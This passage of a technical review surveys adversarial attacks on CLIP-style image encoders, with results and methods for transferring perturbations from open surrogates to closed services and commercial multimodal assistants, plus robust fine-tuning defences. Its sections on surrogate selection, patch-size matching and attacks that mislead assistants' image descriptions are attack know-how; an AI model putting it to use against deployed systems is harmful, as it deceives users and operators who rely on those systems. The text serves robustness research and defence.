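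Hu and colleagues found much larger losses than Liu and colleagues, probably mostly because they used stronger attacks. An ordinary attack on CLIP targets its final output for the whole image, while a detector or segmentation system uses the vectors for individual regions. When Hu and colleagues attacked only the summary token in each layer of their ViT-B/16, the score of one segmentation system with a ViT-B encoder fell from 46.2 on clean images to 22.2. Attacking every patch as well lowered it to 4.2. They also used 25 times as many steps as Liu and colleagues and rescaled the images. Nobody has run the stronger attack on DenseCLIP, so fine-tuning for detection may also give some real protection.

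Another kind of fine-tuning had almost no effect on transfer. Hu and colleagues replaced their surrogate, a ConvNeXt-L CLIP encoder, with a version that its developers had fine-tuned on ImageNet labels. Across seven versions of three segmentation systems, the average score was 53.0 on clean images, 11.2 after attack with the original surrogate, and 10.8 after attack with the fine-tuned one. Four targets scored slightly lower with the fine-tuned surrogate than with the original, and three scored slightly higher. FC-CLIP, which apparently contains the original weights, fell from 63.2 to 1.6 with the fine-tuned surrogate, so the two sets of weights still shared nearly all of their weaknesses. The evidence on fine-tuning ranges from almost no effect to a large one, so an operator can't rely on it to reduce transfer.

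### What the training sets have in common

Encoders trained from scratch share no weights, but their training data may overlap. For example, four fifths of the pairs in Merged-2B, the training set for several EVA-CLIP models, come from LAION-2B. If an attacker uses a surrogate trained on LAION-2B against one of these models, most of the target's training data comes from the same collection as the surrogate's.

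The other overlaps are harder to determine. The pairs in LAION, DataComp and MetaCLIP all came from Common Crawl but were filtered differently, so the common source alone doesn't show how much the datasets overlap. DataComp's best set could lie wholly inside LAION-2B and make up 60% of it, or the two could share almost nothing if the filters chose different pages. Huang and colleagues add that the creators of LAION and DataComp disclose little about what kinds of images the sets contain, and that the sets' size makes a full analysis difficult.

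OpenAI has not released CLIP's training set, so outsiders know how it was built but not which images it contains. MetaCLIP's reconstruction may have a similar mix of subjects without containing the same images. Google's WebLI dataset is also private.

Training data can also link two models even if their training sets share no images, so counting duplicate images would not detect every link. LAION used OpenAI's CLIP to filter LAION-400M, so models trained on that set learned from pairs whose image and text OpenAI's model had already scored as similar.

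### Changing the data but not the architecture

Training the same architecture with the same recipe on different datasets, then testing transfer between the resulting models, would measure the effect of data. Hu and colleagues came fairly close to this by comparing surrogates trained as CLIP models on LAION with surrogates of the same architecture trained to classify ImageNet. The table gives the average score on the same seven versions of three segmentation systems after attack.

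| Surrogate architecture | CLIP training on LAION | Classification training on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 19.9 | 36.8 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 11.2 | 31.1 |

The CLIP-trained models were much better surrogates in both cases. One target appears to contain the ConvNeXt-L surrogate itself, but a gap remains without that target, with ConvNeXt-L figures of 13.0 and 29.5. The LAION models learned from captions and the others from class labels, so the gap could come from the training objective or the data. The comparison also provides little evidence about transfer between two CLIP models trained on different web collections, which is the usual case.

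Suitable models for a cleaner test already exist. Huang and colleagues' larger pools include four ViT-L/14 encoders from the DataComp project, all trained on pairs from the same collection. According to their names, they processed 13 billion examples each during training, in batches of the same size, but their developers filtered the pairs differently or not at all. Huang and colleagues used the four only as members of a pool and don't report how well images transfer from one to another.

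### A paired comparison of OpenAI and LAION

Until someone runs that test, the best evidence comes from a table that Zhao and colleagues made for another purpose, to help them choose surrogates. It includes OpenAI and LAION models in three sizes. One can pair them so that differences between individual models cancel. For a given surrogate size and target size,

same-source advantage = ½ (OO + LL) − ½ (OL + LO)

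where OL is the similarity score when an OpenAI surrogate attacks a LAION target, and the other terms follow the same pattern. Each of the four models appears once on both sides. A surrogate that works well on everything therefore raises both averages equally, and so does a target that is easy to fool. The unknown score that each target would give to unrelated images also cancels.

Take B/32 surrogates and L/14 targets. The two same-source pairs score 0.37 and 0.49, an average of 0.43. The two crossed pairs score 0.43 and 0.31, an average of 0.37. The same-source advantage is 0.06. Zhao and colleagues did not make this calculation, but their scores give the following results for all six combinations:

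| Surrogate → target | OO and LL | OL and LO | Same-source advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| B/32 → L/14 | 0.37, 0.49 | 0.43, 0.31 | 0.060 |
| B/32 → B/16 | 0.55, 0.61 | 0.53, 0.53 | 0.050 |
| B/16 → L/14 | 0.44, 0.51 | 0.43, 0.43 | 0.045 |
| L/14 → B/16 | 0.45, 0.57 | 0.40, 0.55 | 0.035 |
| L/14 → B/32 | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.24, 0.37 | 0.030 |
| B/16 → B/32 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.27, 0.39 | 0.025 |

All six results are positive, with an average of 0.04. Each score is based on 1,000 images, so chance in the choice of images is unlikely to explain the pattern. But the results are not independent, because they reuse the same six models, and retraining one model could shift several rows at once.

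The LAION "L/14" in four of the rows is probably a larger model with the same patch size. The size difference would have a limited effect because the same model appears on both sides of each comparison. The two rows without this model also average 0.04.

Inkawhich and colleagues' results on ImageNet-100 provide a check with a genuine LAION L/14 and an untargeted attack. The same calculation, applied to the relative loss of accuracy, gives a same-source advantage of 4.4 percentage points from B/32 to L/14 and 2.5 points from L/14 to B/32, where the average losses are between 42% and 46%. The effect therefore appears real but small in both studies.

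Matching the target encoder's patch size helps an attacker more than matching the company that trained it. OpenAI's B/32 gives a score of 0.58 to adversarial images made with LAION's B/32, but only 0.37 to those made with OpenAI's B/16.

That gap of 0.21 overstates the average effect, since B/32 targets are unusually sensitive to the surrogate's patch size. Pairing the B/16 and B/32 models in the same way gives a fairer figure. Across OpenAI and LAION, surrogates score 0.54 on average when the target has the same patch size and 0.43 when it has the other one, with every model again appearing equally often in both averages. A matching patch size therefore adds 0.11, about three times as much as a matching source.

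Models from the same source also share more than their training data. OpenAI trained with batches of 32,768 pairs, while the names of LAION's B/32 and B/16 models indicate batches of about 79,000 and 88,000. The number of training examples and details of the code differ too. If any of these makes models from one developer more alike, the calculation counts it as an effect of the source, so the effect of the data alone could be smaller than 0.04. It could also be larger for datasets that differ more than these two. Both cover general web images, and LAION used OpenAI's model to filter its data.

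Another weakness of the pairing is that it removes differences in the targets' baselines but not in their scales. If LAION's targets happened to have a wider range of similarity scores and its surrogates were stronger, the calculation would show a same-source advantage where none existed. The accuracy results make this less likely because they don't use similarity scores.

### Varied data in X-Transfer

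Huang and colleagues' X-Transfer experiments show that an attack can work well without any surrogate trained on the victim's dataset. None of their 16 surrogate encoders was trained on OpenAI's data, WebLI or MetaCLIP, but seven of their nine test encoders were. The universal pattern from these surrogates cut the nine test encoders' accuracy by an average of 69.2%. Even if the other two lost all their accuracy, the seven lost at least 60% on average. Some images may have been in both the surrogates' and the victims' training sets, especially for MetaCLIP, which shares a source with LAION.

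The ten encoders that X-Transfer selected most often from the pool of 64 used a variety of training sets among them: MetaCLIP, DFN (a family of sets filtered by a neural network), DataComp and its unfiltered pool, and Merged-2B. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that varied data helps an attack transfer.

This evidence is suggestive at best. X-Transfer tends to select encoders that the current pattern has not yet fooled, so an encoder in the top ten was hard to fool, which could be due to its size or architecture. Although 28 of the 64 encoders were trained on LAION datasets, Huang and colleagues don't name LAION among the training datasets of the encoders selected most often. This may be because a pattern that fools one LAION encoder tends to fool the others, in which case the attack would soon select them less often. Testing this would require two pools of encoders, equal in size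 and similar in architecture, with one pool trained on a single dataset and the other on many.

The patterns also reflect the training data. Patterns from the standard pools look like buildings mixed with scraps of meaningless text. When Huang and colleagues ran the attack on four CLIP encoders that others had fine-tuned on captioned satellite and aerial photographs, the patterns resembled such photographs. This happened whether the attack added the pattern to ImageNet pictures or to aerial ones, so the resemblance came from the encoders' weights, not from the images used during the attack.

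The choice of those images also had little effect on the attack's success. The average loss of accuracy was 69.2% with ImageNet and 65.4% with MSCOCO. An attacker therefore doesn't need the victim's training images, or even a close substitute for them.

The aerial experiment is limited evidence about pretraining because it concerns fine-tuning data, and Huang and colleagues show only what the patterns look like, not how well they transfer to other encoders. A pattern's appearance is also a poor guide to its effect. When they added a building-like pattern to images of food, OpenAI's L/14 most often classified them as a cheese dish. Its most common label for a set of scenes was "cheese factory", and it classified 99% of CIFAR-100 images as "ray". The pattern evidently pushes the encoder's output in a consistent direction, even though nobody outside OpenAI knows what data it was trained on.

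### An encoder of unknown origin

Training a new CLIP encoder on private web data improves security mainly because attackers can't download the weights, which rules out a white-box attack. The private data itself probably adds little protection if it resembles what other developers collected. If a company instead fine-tunes a public checkpoint, an attacker may achieve much of the effect of a white-box attack by attacking the original encoder's patch features.

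An attacker who knows nothing about such an encoder gains more from covering several patch sizes and architectures than from guessing the source of its training data. Surrogates trained on different datasets are easy to add because many open checkpoints are available, but the gain from the extra datasets alone could be as small as the 0.04 in the paired comparison.

These expectations apply to encoders trained on general web images. An encoder trained from scratch on medical scans or satellite images might rely on different features, and none of these studies measured transfer to one.

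## Tests on closed commercial models

Companies don't publish the weights of their closed models, and they usually don't publish the design of the image encoder either, so an attacker has to guess which open surrogates resemble it. Researchers have hardly tested closed systems that work like zero-shot classifiers. The most direct test found very little transfer, but it used 50 images and an early attack. Most of the recent tests use multimodal assistants, which write answers to questions about pictures. In October 2026, a strong attack with a perturbation budget of 16/255 fooled six of these assistants at rates between 60% and 98%.

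### An embedding service

Of the closed models attacked in these studies, Amazon's Titan is the most similar to CLIP. It is a paid service that embeds images and texts in a shared space, so customers can use it for zero-shot classification. In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) used it to classify ImageNet photographs. They gave each photograph a random target class and altered it, within a limit of 16/255, to match the target's text on two OpenCLIP surrogates, a ViT and a ResNet-50. An attack counted as successful only if Titan chose the target class.

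Only 3% of the images transferred directly. With 50 images, that can only mean one or two.

Attacks that queried the model worked better. A search that used no surrogates and about 20,900 queries per image succeeded on 30% of images. Starting the same search from the transferred images raised success to 42%, with about 18,000 queries per image. At Amazon's price at the time, either attack cost a little over a dollar per image. The gain from using surrogates, from 15 successes to 21, could be chance.

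Zhang and colleagues suggest that Titan may be partly based on CLIP, or that their method works beyond related embedding spaces. Their results on open models make it unlikely that Titan contains the same weights as either surrogate. Images made on the CLIP ViT always fooled ImageBind, which adds sound and other inputs to a pretrained CLIP ViT. Images made on the CLIP ResNet-50 had an 88% success rate against a partly trained version of AudioCLIP, which started from a CLIP ResNet-50, but did not transfer to the finished version. If Titan had contained one of the surrogates, far more than 3% of the images should have transferred.

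This result does not rule out that Titan contains another CLIP checkpoint, because the attack transferred poorly even between CLIP models. Images made on the CLIP ViT never fooled the CLIP ResNet-50, and the reverse attack also failed. Zhang and colleagues also don't mention using random crops or similar transformations, which later attacks rely on, in their transfer attack. The 3% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well a current attack would work. It also excludes any images that Titan assigned to a wrong class other than the target.

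### Image search

Image search services, which return similar pictures or products, also use closed encoders, but their results only loosely indicate how the system classified the uploaded picture. Xu and colleagues tested UnivIntruder on four of these services. They added its universal "hen" pattern to 100 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 16/255 and uploaded them by hand. The table compares UnivIntruder's success rate with the range for four older attacks.

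| Service | UnivIntruder | Four older attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 53% | 6–12% |
| Baidu | 84% | 9–23% |
| Taobao | 68% | 7–16% |
| JD | 79% | 7–21% |

Xu and colleagues defined success generously, counting a hen, any other bird, or an object that only looked like a hen, such as a plate with a hen pattern. For results that matched the target itself, they report only that the rate was above 40% on every service.

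Such a criterion made a large difference in their tests on ordinary ImageNet classifiers. With the same budget, "hen" was the top answer for 30% of images on average, but among the top five for 68%.

Xu and colleagues don't give a success rate for unaltered photographs. Birds make up about 6% of ImageNet's classes, so a few unaltered photographs would have counted as successes. The weakest of the older attacks scored 6% to 9%, which may be little more than this background rate. UnivIntruder's rates are far above it, so the attack clearly worked on all four services.

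However, "hen" was a favourable target. When Xu and colleagues tried five target classes on ImageNet classifiers at 32/255, "hen" had the highest average success rate, at 70%, while "Labrador retriever" reached only 23%. Nobody knows how well a harder target would work on the search services.

Xu and colleagues suggest that Baidu was the easiest to fool because it appears to classify the whole image, as CLIP does, while the other three first locate an object. This can't be the main reason, since JD's rate was only five points lower than Baidu's.

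Neither study tested a commercial labelling service, which returns a list of tags for a picture. The evidence on closed systems that resemble a zero-shot classifier is limited to 50 images tested on one embedding service and 100 images, all with the same target, tested on four search engines.

### From a wrong caption back to the encoder

There is much more evidence on assistants, but it is less direct. An assistant resizes the picture, runs it through an image encoder, and converts the encoder's output into inputs for a language model, which writes an answer. The attack is designed to change the encoder's output, but the experimenter sees only the answer.

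Xu and colleagues also showed images with the hen pattern to three assistants and sorted the answers by what they mentioned.

| Answer | Claude 3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a hen | 52% | 34% | 16% |
| A hen and the original subject | 28% | 30% | 38% |
| Both, with the hen described as an unnatural layer | 0% | 10% | 24% |
| Something else | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| Only the original subject | 16% | 20% | 18% |

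They count the first two rows as successes, which gives 80% for Claude 3.5, 64% for GPT-4 and 54% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 mentioned a hen about equally often, in 78% and 80% of answers, so the pattern evidently reached the language model in both. The attack succeeded less often on GPT-4o mostly because GPT-4o often recognised the hen as an overlay. A zero-shot classifier cannot report an overlay, because it must choose one class.

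A classifier can also be easier to fool than a system that generates something from the same embedding. Zhang and colleagues' query-based attack made ImageBind classify 98% of images as the target class, but when they fed the altered images' embeddings to an image generator, none of the pictures showed that class. With more queries, classification success stayed at 98%, while the average similarity to the target text rose from 0.26 to 0.37 and 38% of the generated pictures showed the target. A failed attack on an assistant is therefore weak evidence that a classifier with the same encoder would be safe.

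Some failed attacks still make an assistant's answers worse. Li and colleagues examined the answers that assistants gave after three older attacks had failed. Many were vague, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". These made up 45% to 76% of the answers on Gemini 2.0, 11% to 29% on Claude 3.5 and 6% to 21% on GPT-4o. An assistant can give a vague answer when it has trouble interpreting the image, but a classifier might return a wrong label.

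Successful attacks seem to take effect in the encoder. Zhao and colleagues ran M-Attack-V2 on GPT-5 at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and it succeeded in 100%, 96% and 99% of cases. OpenAI's o3 sometimes zoomed in on odd patches, but its final answer was still close to the attacker's target. Nie and colleagues also found that more reasoning gave no reliable protection. If the encoder had supplied sound visual information and the errors came only from careless interpretation, extra reasoning should have corrected more of them.

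### Early results on assistants

By 2024, attacks with CLIP surrogates worked on leading assistants. Liu and colleagues used their 12 surrogates to make images resemble one of five targets, and a GPT model judged whether each assistant's description mentioned the target. The table gives the success rates in per cent at two budgets.

| Target | GPT-4o, 8/255 | GPT-4o, 16/255 | Claude 3.5, 8/255 | Claude 3.5, 16/255 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 8/255 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 16/255 |
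|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 58 | 99 | 56 | 91 | 40 | 92 |
| Bird | 56 | 97 | 38 | 80 | 38 | 83 |
| Ship | 57 | 91 | 41 | 79 | 35 | 82 |
| Deer | 40 | 89 | 37 | 74 | 29 | 82 |
| Car | 22 | 52 | 18 | 42 | 16 | 50 |

On GPT-4o, the average success rate over the five targets was 47% at 8/255 and 86% at 16/255. The choice of target mattered as much as doubling the perturbation budget. "Car" had the lowest rate at both budgets on all nine assistants in the study, so the cause is probably the target or the attack rather than any one assistant. The attack pulls each image towards a target picture, and an unlucky choice of car picture might explain the low rates.

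Counting a mention of the target as success is lenient, because a description of a cat beside the original subject would pass. Liu and colleagues also used a stricter test, which rejects images that the judge considers badly distorted. At 8/255, the success rate on this test was still above 30% for most targets.

In 2025, Li and colleagues reported that M-Attack, using only three CLIP surrogates, succeeded more than 90% of the time on GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and OpenAI's reasoning model o1. It did much worse on Claude 3.5.

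### Assistants in late 2026

Zhao and colleagues tested M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 on six newer assistants in a paper revised in October 2026. M-Attack-V2 used its usual four CLIP surrogates. Both attacks used a perturbation budget of 16/255 and a success threshold of 0.3. The first three columns come from 100 image pairs and the last two from 1,000.

| Assistant | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | M-Attack-V2, every keyword | M-Attack, 1,000 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 1,000 pairs |
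|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 20% | 28% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 16% | 26% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 18% | 32% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | 48% | – | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 47% | 87% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 35% | 72% | 88% |

The three GPT-6 models were clearly harder to fool than the others, but M-Attack-V2 still succeeded against them more than half the time, even on the larger sample. An attacker can often make these models report roughly the subject of the target picture, but few of their answers contained every keyword for it.

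Zhao and colleagues chose the four surrogates using results on older assistants (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5), so the newer models are a fair test of that choice.

Adding two surrogates from outside the CLIP family, DINOv2 and the small multimodal model InternVL3-1B, raised the attack success rate from 60% to 73% on GPT-6 Astra, from 61% to 75% on GPT-6.1 Sol and from 76% to 83% on GPT-6 Luna. This agrees with the earlier finding that DINOv2 helps a CLIP ensemble, although part of the gain may come from having six surrogates instead of four.

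Smaller budgets reduced success sharply on most assistants. The next table gives results for five of the six, without Claude Sonnet 5.5.

| Assistant | M-Attack-V2, 4/255 | M-Attack-V2, 8/255 | M-Attack-V2, 16/255 | M-Attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 13% | 44% | 68% | 23% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 51% | 64% | 18% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19% | 49% | 58% | 12% |
| Grok 4.7 | 57% | 98% | 100% | 75% |
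| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 69% | 94% | 47% |

None of the five attacks in the comparison succeeded more than 20% of the time on a GPT-6 model at a perturbation budget of 4/255. Grok 4.7 was far more vulnerable, and M-Attack-V2 fooled it more than half the time at the same budget.

People can't reliably spot the changes, even at the largest perturbation budget, 16/255. In a test by Zhao and colleagues, participants labeled pictures as clean or altered. At 16/255, they identified 42% of the altered pictures and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean ones. At 8/255, the figures were 27% and 7%.

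Nie and colleagues tested O-Attack in September 2026 on ten commercial assistants, also at 16/255. It succeeded in 77.1% of cases on average, compared with 36.2% for M-Attack and 44.0% for FOA-Attack, which also matches the features of individual image patches. All three attacks used the same three CLIP surrogates. The success rate rose from 29% with M-Attack to 77% with O-Attack on GPT-5.4, from 43% to 82% on Claude 4.6, and from 38% to 81% on Gemini 3.1.

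The two groups tested different assistants and used different success thresholds, so their averages can't show whether O-Attack or M-Attack-V2 is more effective. The same attack, M-Attack, had an average success rate of 62% on the six assistants Zhao and colleagues tested and 36% on the ten Nie and colleagues tested.

### Inferring the hidden encoder from the surrogates

If an attack works only with certain surrogates, the closed model might contain a similar encoder. Zhao and colleagues' search for good surrogates provides a way to examine this possibility. They ran M-Attack-V2 with pairs of encoders that share a patch size, and then with six mixtures of four encoders, each of which included both B/32 models.

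| Surrogates | Patch size | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two DINOv2 models | 14 | 91% | 5% | 81% |
| Two large CLIP models | 14 | 94% | 6% | 92% |
| OpenAI and LAION B/16 | 16 | 96% | 16% | 91% |
| OpenAI and LAION B/32 | 32 | 79% | 70% | 59% |
| Six mixtures of four models | Mixed | 97–99% | 59–73% | 90–97% |

On Claude 3.7, the B/32 pair succeeded in 70% of cases and the 14-pixel CLIP pair in 6%, a gap far too large to be due to chance with 100 images. The mixtures did about as well on Claude 3.7 as the B/32 pair alone, so the two B/32 models seem to account for nearly all of the mixtures' success there. On GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the B/32 pair was the weakest of the four pairs.

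This looks like the pattern among known encoders, where B/32 targets were hard to fool with surrogates that had smaller patches, while B/16 targets were vulnerable to both B/16 and B/32 surrogates. By analogy, Claude 3.7's encoder would have large patches, and the other two models' encoders would have small ones.

The analogy has a serious weakness, because nobody outside the companies knows how the assistants resize images. The patch size that matters to the attacker is the area a patch covers in the uploaded picture:

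effective patch size = encoder's patch size × uploaded width / width the encoder receives

If a service shrinks a 224-pixel picture to 112 pixels and cuts it into 16-pixel patches, each patch covers 32 pixels of the upload, as in a B/32. If another service enlarges the picture to 448 pixels and uses 32-pixel patches, each patch covers 16 pixels of the upload, as in a B/16. The surrogate results could at most indicate this effective patch size, not the patch size the encoder actually uses.

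The results might not indicate even the patch size of an assistant's encoder. Perturbations made on encoders with 32-pixel patches may contain coarser patterns, which would survive blurring or compression better. An assistant that filters its images, or whose encoder ignores fine texture, could therefore be vulnerable only to perturbations from the B/32 pair, whatever its patch size.

Success with a particular surrogate is even weaker evidence of how the closed encoder was trained. Attacks on GPT-4o worked nearly as well with two DINOv2 surrogates, which were trained without text, as with two CLIP surrogates of the same patch size. Success with CLIP surrogates therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o contains a CLIP encoder.

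A better test would run the same four pairs on open assistants with known encoders and check whether the most successful pair correctly indicates the encoder's patch size. Sending the same altered pictures at several resolutions would help separate the effect of patch size from that of resizing. Zhao and colleagues did neither, since they only wanted a strong set of surrogates. Whatever the explanation, an attacker using a set without a B/32 model could have failed almost entirely against Claude 3.7.

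### Small samples and repeated runs

Most of these rates come from 100 image pairs, so they could easily be off by ten points either way. With 1,000 pairs, the margin is about three points.

Rates were also lower on the larger sample. For M-Attack-V2, the average over the five assistants tested on both samples fell from 78% to 70%. The usual 100 pairs may be slightly easier than the rest, but the two attacks ranked in the same order on every assistant.

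Results also varied between repeated tests, as in the earlier figures for GPT-6 Luna. On GPT-6 Astra, three comparisons with M-Attack-V2's standard settings gave 60%, 68% and 69%. Zhao and colleagues apparently used the same 100 pairs each time, so the choice of images can't explain the differences. They may come from the attack's random crops, or from the assistants and the judge answering differently each time.

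The attack is usually tested on ordinary photographs, but Zhao and colleagues also altered aerial photographs and chest X-rays to resemble the same kinds of target picture. On the X-rays, M-Attack-V2 had a success rate of 97% on GPT-4o, 83% on Claude 3.7 and 95% on Gemini 2.5. The rate for Claude 3.7 was lower on everyday scenes, at 67%.

### Language models as judges

Zhao and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol to judge the answers in their main tests, including its own. A judge with tendencies similar to the attacked model's may be biased in how it interprets ambiguous descriptions, and the paper doesn't compare the judge's success scores with human ones. Keywords leave less room for interpretation, but GPT-6.1 Sol also decided whether they matched.

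M-Attack-V2 worked better on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on GPT-6 Astra at every keyword threshold. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, 99% of answers to M-Attack-V2 images matched at least a quarter of the target's keywords and 88% matched at least half. On GPT-6 Astra, the shares were 69% and 50%.

### Changing versions

An attack's success rate on one version of an assistant is a poor predictor of its rate on the next. With the same four surrogates and budget, M-Attack-V2 succeeded in 99% of cases on GPT-4o, 100% on GPT-5 and 60% on GPT-6 Astra. Its success rate on Anthropic's models rose from 67% on Claude 3.7 to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5, while its rate on Google's hardly changed, with 97% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 95% on Gemini 3.8 Flash.

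Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge for the older models and GPT-6.1 Sol for the newer ones, and they also changed the sampling settings. A stricter judge could help explain the fall for OpenAI but not the rise for Anthropic. The companies probably changed how their assistants process images, but outsiders can't tell whether the change was to the encoder, the resizing or the training of the whole system. Because companies can update a model without changing its name, an exact replication may soon become impossible.

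### Missing results for clean images

Interpreting a success rate requires knowing how often an unaltered picture would pass the same test. Zhao and colleagues don't report this, but the results of a very weak attack give a rough idea. AttackVLM, the 2023 method, succeeded at most 5% of the time on any of the six newer assistants. Yet 11% to 18% of the answers matched at least a quarter of the target's keywords, presumably because everyday scenes have people, streets or animals in common.

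The judge's score therefore has a low background rate, so the missing baseline does not explain the high success rates on these assistants. Even M-Attack-V2's 13% on GPT-6 Astra at 4/255 is probably a real effect, since AttackVLM reached only 2% in the same setting. The loosest keyword measure is less trustworthy, and a result of 20% on it would be almost no evidence that an attack had worked.

For anyone who runs a zero-shot classifier, a more important baseline is how often the assistant recognises the original subject before and after the attack. Both figures are needed to calculate the relative loss of accuracy that studies of open CLIP models report. Xu and colleagues' sorted answers are the closest data. GPT-4o still mentioned the original subject in 80% of its answers to images with the hen pattern, and Claude 3.5 did so in 44%, but the study has no matching figures for clean images.

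## Whether robust encoders and image preprocessing stop transferred images

Most adversarial images made on ordinary CLIP models don't fool an encoder trained to resist attack, at least with perturbations up to 8/255. Images made on robust surrogates fool it more often, though far less often than a white-box attack does. Preprocessing, such as compressing or denoising each image before classification, takes less compute than training a robust encoder, but the evidence for it is weaker because most tests use images made by attackers who didn't anticipate preprocessing.

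### Fine-tuning with and without labels

Most robust CLIP encoders are public checkpoints that have been trained further on adversarial images, a process called adversarial fine-tuning. The two best-known methods, TeCoA and FARE, use different losses.

TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), which Mao and colleagues published in 2023, uses class labels:

minimise over weights: E[ max over δ of −log p_y(x + δ) ]

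Here p_y is the zero-shot probability of the correct class y among the 1,000 ImageNet classes. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) points out two weaknesses of this loss. The loss depends only on where an embedding lies relative to the 1,000 class texts, so training can distort the embedding's relation to any other text. It also doesn't depend on the embedding's length, which many multimodal models use.

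Their own method, FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings), needs no labels:

minimise over weights: E[ max over δ of ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖² ]

f₀ is the original encoder, which stays fixed, and f is the copy in training. The inner maximisation closely resembles the untargeted "Away From Start" attack, so FARE trains against the kind of attack that much of the research on transfer uses. If the loss fell to zero, every clean image would keep its old embedding, and an operator could swap the new encoder into an existing system without retraining anything else.

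In practice the embeddings move a little. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that no image-text similarity can change by more than

2 · ‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖ / ‖f₀(x)‖

If fine-tuning moves an embedding by 1% of its length, each similarity can change by up to 0.02. In the cat-and-dog example, where the similarities were 0.27 and 0.24, that could be enough to change the predicted label, so the bound doesn't guarantee that fine-tuning preserves accuracy.

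The next table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and four fine-tuned versions. Fine-tuning each version took two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP originally. The last two columns show accuracy under white-box attack.

| Encoder and training budget | ImageNet, clean | 13 other datasets, clean | 13 others, 2/255 | 13 others, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
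| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

TeCoA improves accuracy on ImageNet, whose labels it trains on, but lowers average accuracy on other datasets by 13 to 19 points. FARE lowers it by 6 to 12 points. The drop is much larger on some datasets. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, all four versions reduced accuracy from 63% to between 18% and 26%.

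Adversarial training on web-scale image-text data reduces accuracy less than FARE does, though it takes far more computation. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) built versions of the multimodal model LLaVA with different encoders and scored their captions with CIDEr, which rewards wording that matches people's captions for the same image and can exceed 100. Averaged over two datasets, LLaVA scored 100.3 with ordinary CLIP, 87.6 with FARE and 96.1 with AdvXLCLIP-L, an encoder of the same size trained on web-scale data in this way. Under the strongest white-box attack at 8/255, the scores fell to 1.1, 13.0 and 41.6.

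### Ordinary surrogates against robust targets

Schlarmann and colleagues also tested transferred images. They ran an untargeted attack at 4/255 on OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, both using OpenAI's ViT-L/14, then fed the altered images to LLaVA with each of three encoders. The table gives CIDEr scores on COCO.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Clean images | Images made on OpenFlamingo | Images made on LLaVA with CLIP |
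|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 25.5 | 3.1 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 88.3 | 93.5 | 95.7 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 | 108.8 | 105.3 |

The attack had no measurable effect on the robust encoders, although both started from the weights that the attacker used. Their scores are higher under attack only because the clean scores come from the full dataset and the scores under attack come from a sample of 500 images.

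However, this test lacks a control that uses an ordinary CLIP encoder with different weights. A simple attack at 4/255 often transfers poorly between ordinary CLIP models too, so we can't tell how much of the protection comes from robust training and how much from the change of weights.

Malik and colleagues ran a harder test at 16/255. They altered 100 images with 50 steps of the SSA-CWA ensemble attack on five surrogates (ViT-L/14, ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16, ConvNeXt-L and SigLIP), then used GPT-4 to check whether LLaVA's descriptions still named the main object. LLaVA was 10–12% more accurate with either of two encoders adversarially trained on web-scale data than with the best of the other robust encoders. The choice of robust encoder evidently still matters at this budget, but none of the surrogates was robust.

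### Robust surrogates against robust targets

An attacker who expects a robust encoder can use a robust surrogate. Malik and colleagues tested this with four versions of LLaVA. Two used AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, large encoders adversarially trained first on web-scale image-text data and then on ImageNet. The attack was untargeted and had a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table gives CIDEr scores on COCO, with white-box results in parentheses.

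| Surrogate | CLIP target | FARE target | AdvXL-H target | AdvXL-G target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 126.5 | 117.9 | 108.4 | 110.4 |
| CLIP | (2.0) | 114.1 | 108.4 | 109.8 |
| FARE | 44.9 | (19.1) | 105.3 | 104.6 |
| AdvXL-H | 111.8 | 96.6 | (44.1) | 95.1 |
| AdvXL-G | 113.8 | 100.2 | 93.1 | (46.6) |

Robust surrogates fool robust targets better than ordinary CLIP does. Images made on CLIP removed 3% of the FARE target's caption score and less than 1% of the AdvXL targets' scores, while images made on the AdvXL models removed 14% to 18% from the other robust targets. The AdvXL surrogates also did better on VQAv2, a set of questions about pictures, where they caused losses of 5% to 9%, compared with less than 1% for CLIP. Most of the effect still failed to transfer, since white-box attacks removed 58% to 84% of the robust models' caption scores.

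The caption scores hardly support Malik and colleagues' conclusion that images transfer well within an encoder family and poorly between families. Images made on either AdvXL surrogate lowered FARE's score by a slightly larger fraction than the other AdvXL model's score. Transfer between CLIP and FARE was mostly from FARE to CLIP, with images made on FARE removing 64% of the CLIP target's score.

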